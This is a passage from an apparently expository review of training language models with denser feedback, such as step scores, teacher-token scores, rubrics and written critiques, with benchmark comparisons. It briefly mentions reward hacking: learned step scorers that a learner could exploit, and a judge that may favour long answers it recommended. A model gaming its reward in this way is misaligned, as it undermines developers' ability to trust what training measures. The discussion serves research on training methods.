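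Scoring individual steps can help a model judge answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on steps and used them to train a model that picked the best of many answers to each mathematics problem. Its picks were right on 78 per cent of a set of test problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on final results. But the model only chose between finished answers, and a learner trained against the same scores could learn to exploit them.

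DeepSeek tried scoring individual reasoning steps for R1 and gave up. The first published version of its R1 report listed this as one of two failed attempts, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts. Steps in ordinary reasoning are hard to define and hard to check automatically, and a learned scorer brings back reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that step scores might have stopped R1 from learning to correct itself. This is a plausible conjecture, since a model that loses points for every false start may stop exploring. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) says interest in step scores declined after training on results alone succeeded. Some researchers have since returned to step scores, looking for ones that don't depend on a separately trained judge or, as in *GRPO-VPS* (2026), for steps that a program can verify.

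The clearest measurement of what denser scores can do comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model rates every token by how likely it would have been to write the same thing at that point:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

The score is 0 if the student and teacher give a word the same probability, and −2.3 if the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that led to the mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from those phrases.

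To compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, the company first trained a model on mathematics problems with a score for each whole answer. It then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for the first run, and needed 50 to 100 times less computing.

Both models learned from numbers, so learning from numbers doesn't explain why the first run was slow. The first model had to search for solutions, like someone looking for the exit in the maze with ten forks. The copy had guidance from a teacher model that could already solve the problems and gave it a number for every token. Producing that teacher required the slow training first.

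### Marked passages and rubrics

People can also score parts of an answer separately. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the parts of an answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or factually wrong, and to note missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each category and gave most of the scores at the end of the sentence or phrase being scored. This produced better answers than training on overall preferences. In a separate test on reducing toxic language, scoring each sentence reduced toxicity to 0.08 on a standard measure, compared with 0.13 for scoring the whole text.

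This method keeps some of the information that a preference discards, namely the location and type of each fault. Developers could also change the weights on the categories to get shorter or more complete answers. They still had to choose those weights, just as the owner of the delivery robot had to decide how many deliveries would offset a collision.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for marking answers to a particular question. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language. A language model checks each item, and a program adds up the points. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) found that training with rubrics improved results on a medical benchmark by up to about 30 per cent compared with training with a judge that gave a single overall mark.

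Rubrics probably help because graders can answer "does it advise urgent care?" more consistently than "how good is this out of ten?". They also let people train models on subjects without an answer key. But the usual training algorithm receives only the total, which is 5 both for an incomprehensible answer that advises urgent care without asking about other symptoms and for a clear, thorough answer that tells the patient to wait until Monday.

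## Language models trained on written feedback, 2022 to 2026

Much of what a test suite or a judge produces is text, which a program then turns into a number. When code crashes, for example, the computer prints an error message and the training program records a 0. From 2022 on, researchers looked for ways to use the text as well. It can go into the model's prompt, into new training examples, or into the calculation that changes the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it.

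### Lessons kept in the prompt

In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues, the model wrote a note after a failed attempt about what had gone wrong, and read the note before trying again. The method did not change the model's weights, so the lesson lasted only as long as the note stayed in the prompt.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, described a program that looks for one prompt to use on every question of a given kind. It repeats four steps:

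1. It tries a prompt on a few training questions and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any text from the grader, such as compiler errors.
2. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions led to the failures and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same questions, the program adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set.
4. The program picks a prompt from the pool to improve next.

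GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on only a few questions, because always picking the prompt with the best average could leave the search stuck. Suppose only prompt A solves three of the questions and only prompt B solves a fourth. GEPA then picks B a quarter of the time, because B may contain a lesson that A lacks.

One task needed two searches to answer each question. The prompt for the second search began as a single line asking for a query, and GEPA turned it into long instructions with examples. For instance, the instructions direct the model to search for the wider region when the question is about that region but the first document gives the population of a parish. A score could convey that rule only indirectly, over many attempts.

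Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the training method that compares scores within a group of attempts. GRPO had 24,000 attempts. Across six tasks GEPA did 6 per cent better on average and up to 20 per cent better, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. (This count leaves out the work of reading the records and rewriting the prompts.)

Some of the improvements GEPA finds are in how a model presents its answers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt included instructions to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had narrowly failed to match the answer key now matched it. This helps anyone who needs that format, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

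*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a simpler prompt search that gave competitive results, though GRPO did better on some tasks. This makes sense if an instruction helps only when the model can already follow it. Song and colleagues found results consistent with this explanation when they tested Feedback Descent, another method that improves text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the model started at about 6 per cent and stayed there with Feedback Descent, but reached 37 per cent with GRPO. On story writing, Feedback Descent scored 8.25 out of 10 and GRPO scored 6.83.

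### Copying revised answers

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had a language model revise its answers using written feedback. They then trained the model to give the revised answers to the original requests without seeing the feedback, so that the improvements would be permanent.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, did something similar without a human critic. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. The second stage returned to reinforcement learning with a score.

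The common version of this method keeps a revision only if it is better than the first answer, so the model learns nothing from failed revisions. In Song and colleagues' tests, this version did worse than a method that also learned from failures.

### A failed program and its error message

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that averages a list of numbers and returns 0 if the list is empty. The model writes three lines:

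1. `def average(xs):`
2. `total = sum(xs)`
3. `return total / len(xs)`

The program crashes on the empty-list test, so it scores 0. If all eight attempts in the group fail, GRPO makes no change. If one of the others passes, the group average is 1/8, and every token in this program gets −0.125, including those in the two correct lines.

The computer has also printed a message, though, saying that line 3 divided by zero. Hübotter and colleagues use such messages in Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. They add the message to the prompt and run the same model over the program it has already written. For each token, the training program calculates

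score = log(probability with the feedback) − log(probability without it)

Thinking Machines scored tokens in much the same way, but with a stronger model as the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues use the same model as the teacher, give it extra information, and call it the *self-teacher*. *Self-distillation* means training a model to produce unaided what it produces when shown extra information.

At the start of line 3, the model might give `return` a probability of 0.90 and `if` 0.05. After reading the message, it might give them 0.30 and 0.60, because the code should check for an empty list before dividing.

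| Token | GRPO, all eight fail | GRPO, one of eight passes | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in lines 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.125 | About 0 |
| `return` in line 3 | 0 | −0.125 | −1.10 |
| `if`, which the model did not write | No score | No score | +2.48 |

The error message gives the line but not the fix. The model has to know enough Python to work out the fix itself, which probably explains why SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. On one small model with 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

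Hübotter and colleagues' main test used 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 per cent after training with GRPO and 48.8 per cent after training with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO also has to reread each program, but this added little computing because rereading a program takes far less than writing one.

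The error messages account for only part of this. When another attempt in the group had passed, the self-teacher could also see that correct program. Hübotter and colleagues tried the sources separately, training for 60 steps:

| What the self-teacher saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other test output | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
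| Both, and the failed attempt as well | 44.5% |

Using test output alone gave a slightly lower result than the 41.2 per cent GRPO eventually reached. The correct attempts didn't come from a human or a stronger model, but identifying them required a score.

In another test, they averaged each attempt's token scores into a single number, like the one GRPO uses. This still beat GRPO, but keeping the scores separate worked better. So the feedback helped even when it could no longer identify where the model had made its mistake.

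Written messages made the clearest difference on nine very hard problems. The untrained model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving any one of them in 64 attempts, and GRPO learns nothing from a problem until an attempt succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues trained on one problem at a time and allowed about 2,750 attempts. SDPO found a solution in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated attempts alone and 35.6 per cent for a model that kept the earlier feedback in its prompt.

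### Testing on new problems

The main coding result has a serious weakness because it doesn't show whether the model could solve problems it wasn't trained on. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems with half of the tests hidden, then measured accuracy on the same problems with all the tests, so passing the hidden tests shows only that a program works.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside. After 200 training steps, accuracy had changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

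| Model | SDPO, training problems with hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had mostly learned to solve the problems it trained on. On the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook it even on those problems after about 160 steps. The original comparison had stopped at around 80.

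Hübotter and colleagues also trained models on science questions and on calling software tools, and for these tasks they did test on new questions. SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. In the repeat, which used Qwen3-8B and longer training, SDPO averaged 66.1 and GRPO 67.0. Training on one science with SDPO also lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. The original paper had reported little forgetting on general benchmarks after training on code, so the damage seems to depend on what the model learns and which other skills the researchers test.

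One likely cause is *leakage*. If the correct attempt given to the self-teacher uses an unusual trick, the self-teacher assigns that trick a higher probability, even though nothing in the question suggests it. The model can then match the self-teacher only by memorising which trick goes with which question. *DemoPSD* (2026) argues that useful guidance dominates early in training and leakage dominates later, which would explain why SDPO starts fast and then falls behind.

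*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proposes a remedy that uses the ordinary score to determine whether the tokens in an attempt become more or less likely, and the self-teacher to determine only by how much. In the averaging program, `return` would get a larger penalty than the first two lines, but `if` would get no direct encouragement.

Feedback that contains less information may also leak less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the correct steps of an answer and rewrote only the wrong ones. A model trained with a self-teacher that saw this critique scored 5.27 points higher than one whose self-teacher saw a full reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than one trained with GRPO.

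Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether the extra information mattered in a related method, where the self-teacher is given a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Qwen3-8B scored 63.1 per cent before training and 65.0 after it. It reached 65.3 when the self-teacher was given no solution, and 65.1 when it was given the solution to a different problem, so the correct solution did not explain the gain. In further tests, they traced most of the benefit to the self-teacher's longer style of reasoning, which the model had copied.

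### Learning to do without the critic

During training, Song and colleagues had the model write an answer, receive a critique, and write a second answer. They judged their methods by the first answer because users of the finished model want a good answer the first time and usually don't have a critique from a person to give it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first and the revised answers mostly taught the model to revise. Its first answers were usually no better than those of a model trained without critiques.

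Their first method trains the model to give its second answer in reply to the original question, much as Scheurer and colleagues did, but it also learns from revisions that fail. Each revision gets

advantage = score of the second answer − average score of the first answers

Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. Two of eight first answers are right, for an average of 0.25, and all eight revisions are right after the critiques. If GRPO compared the revisions with one another, each would get 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Compared with the first answers' average, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and a failed revision would get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

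In principle, an answer written with the help of a critique should count for less if the model would rarely have written it without one. The standard correction weights each answer by the product of one probability ratio per token. If each of 100 tokens is 5 per cent less likely without the critique, the product is about 0.006, so the weights of long answers vary widely. Song and colleagues found that training worked better without the correction, even though leaving it out biases the result.

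The second method trains the model to predict the critique from the question and its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Weston's question-answering program of 2016 learned from its teacher's replies in the same way. When every answer in a group scores 0, the critiques still differ, so the model can learn from them.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the accuracy of its first answers. (Story writing is marked out of 10.)

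| Task | Before training | GRPO on first answers | GRPO on both answers | Copying revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Number-grid puzzle | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
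| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The fairest comparison is with GRPO on both answers, because that model also got critiques and a second try. The gains over it are very large on two of the puzzles, where training and test questions were alike. On AIME, which has 30 questions, the gain is about a quarter of a question.

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, they replaced each one with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. The revision-copying method then did clearly worse on both the liars puzzle and MATH500, so a second try and one bit of information were not enough to match its performance with full critiques.

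However, a much stronger model wrote the critiques. It had 235 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as the learner, and could probably solve many of the puzzles itself. Some of the improvement may come from a large model teaching a small one through critiques, and developers training the strongest available model would have no stronger model to write them.

The model that learned to predict critiques could also write its own. When it criticised and revised its answers after training, its accuracy rose for a few rounds and then levelled off.

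### Pooling failed attempts

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, also had the model revise its answers, but showed it several failures at once. One attempt may set up a problem correctly and then make an arithmetic error, while another gets the arithmetic right on a faulty set-up. Their method, GOLF, works as follows:

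1. The model writes a group of answers, and a judge gives each one a score and a critique.
2. The program puts all the failed answers and their critiques into a single prompt, and the model writes a group of revisions.
3. If the original group did very badly, the program replaces one of its failed answers with a successful revision.
4. The program trains the model on this group, and also on the task of revising.

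When eight answers are scored pass or fail, the third step applies only if all eight fail. GRPO alone would learn nothing from them, because every score equals the group average. After the replacement, the average is 1/8, so the revision gets +0.875 and each remaining failure gets −0.125.

Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with GRPO and with Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that revises each answer using only its own critique.

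| Test | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and writing, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9 | 40.9 | 50.2 |
| Chat and writing, Qwen-3-8B | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen-3-8B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen-3-8B | 38.0 | 37.9 | 41.7 |
| Programming, Qwen-3-8B | 44.1 | Not tested | 47.7 |

One of the six scores behind GOLF's Llama average, a length-adjusted win rate of 69.67, looks too high. GRPO scored 43.19 on the same benchmark, and the paper's text reports that GOLF's lead there was 12.7 per cent, which would make GOLF's score about 48.7. The average would then be 46.7, still well ahead of the others.

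Both sources of feedback helped. Removing the critiques lowered results on the chat and writing tests by 18.9 per cent, and removing the other attempts lowered them by 12.2 per cent. In mathematics the other attempts mattered slightly more: results fell by 6.6 per cent without them and by 4.9 per cent without the critiques. Inserting a revision into every group, instead of only the worst groups, was considerably less effective.

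The main claim for GOLF is that it is 2.2 times as sample-efficient as training on scores alone. On three chat benchmarks, it matched GRPO's final result in less than half as many training steps. But a GOLF step can involve generating a second group of answers. If that group is as large as the first, a step can produce up to twice as many answers, so GOLF may need only about 10 per cent fewer answers overall, before counting the critiques. GOLF also reached higher final scores, which are better evidence for the method than its speed.

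The critic is a concern here too. For chat and writing, Huang and colleagues used the same 235-billion-parameter model as Song and colleagues. For mathematics, the critic saw the correct answer while writing its critique, which can steer the model towards an answer the critic could not have found alone. In programming, the feedback came from running the code, without such help. But that test divided the problems the same way as SDPO's, so it doesn't show that the model could solve new ones. SDPO scored 47.5 on it, almost the same as GOLF.

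### Recommending the next book

In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried written feedback on a task where no critic knows the right answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict which product a customer would choose next, using Amazon reviews of books, baby products and phone accessories.

A larger model simulated the customer. It read summaries of the customer's earlier reviews and of other people's reviews of the suggested product, then wrote a rating and a comment. In one example, the customer had liked *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter*, and the recommender suggested *Twilight*. The larger model generated a request for "less romance and more adventure", and the recommender changed its suggestion to *The Lightning Thief*. The training program scored both suggestions by whether they matched the customer's actual next choice, with larger penalties for wrong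 suggestions to which the recommender had given a higher probability.

The table gives the share of cases in which the customer's real choice was among the model's top ten suggestions.

| Products | Before reinforcement learning | Scores only | Scores and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone accessories | 4.62% | 4.77% | 5.25% |
| Baby products | 2.34% | 2.47% | 2.79% |
| Books | 5.67% | 5.87% | 6.23% |

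The gains are small in absolute terms, but the comparisons are unusually careful. When Chen and colleagues removed the comments, they let the model make twice as many first suggestions, so both versions learned from the same number of suggestions. The version with comments still did better. It took 1.47 times as long to train, but the version without comments needed about 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same reward. If the extra time was spread evenly over the steps, the version with comments reached that reward roughly 1.3 times as fast.

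They also tried replacing the comments with "I like it" or "I do not like it", which gave about the same results as no feedback. Comments meant for a different customer gave worse results than no feedback, even though the training program still scored every suggestion. Part of the benefit of relevant comments may come from the product reviews, since the recommender saw only codes for the products.

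### Wrong feedback and the remaining score

Xu and colleagues analysed a hidden-sequence puzzle and found that learning was far easier when the feedback gave the position of the first mistake than when it gave only a pass or fail. Written feedback has this large advantage when one message rules out many possibilities that a reward would leave open.

By their measure, feedback is never harder to learn from than reward as long as it helps to tell apart any two explanations of the task that predict different rewards. A comment such as "nicely laid out" doesn't meet this condition if a critic is just as likely to write it about a wrong proof as about a right one.

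They also designed an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every explanation that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the explanation with the highest predicted reward and takes the best action under that explanation. Its average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero as it makes more attempts. A version that used a language model to propose the explanations did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than ordinary step-by-step prompting.

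The guarantee depends on the feedback being right on average. Occasional errors do little harm, but a critic who makes the same mistake every time can lead the algorithm to discard the correct explanation. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses this by treating each interpretation of the feedback as a proposal to test before relying on it. In a film recommendation task, the method succeeded within 20 tries 73 per cent of the time, compared with at most 42 per cent for the prompting methods tested. It also handled corrupted interpretations better, provided it could still recognise a false one. Like Maclin and Shavlik's game player, which used its results to unlearn bad advice, the method needs evidence besides the advice.

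When models train on revisions, the score supplies that evidence. A bad critique usually leads to a bad revision, which scores low, so neither GOLF nor Song and colleagues' first method encourages the model to repeat it. The mismatched comments on products show that this protection is incomplete. SDPO has less protection, because the model learns to match the self-teacher whether or not the self-teacher's changes would make the program pass. When Hübotter and colleagues mixed in GRPO's scores, it helped a weak model with 0.6 billion parameters and slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

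A score can reveal a bad critique only if the same mistake doesn't affect the score. In programming, the same tests produce the error messages and decide whether a program passes, but they are usually reliable. In GOLF's chat training, one language model both wrote the critiques and gave the scores. If that judge overrates long answers, it will recommend a longer answer and then give that answer a higher score.
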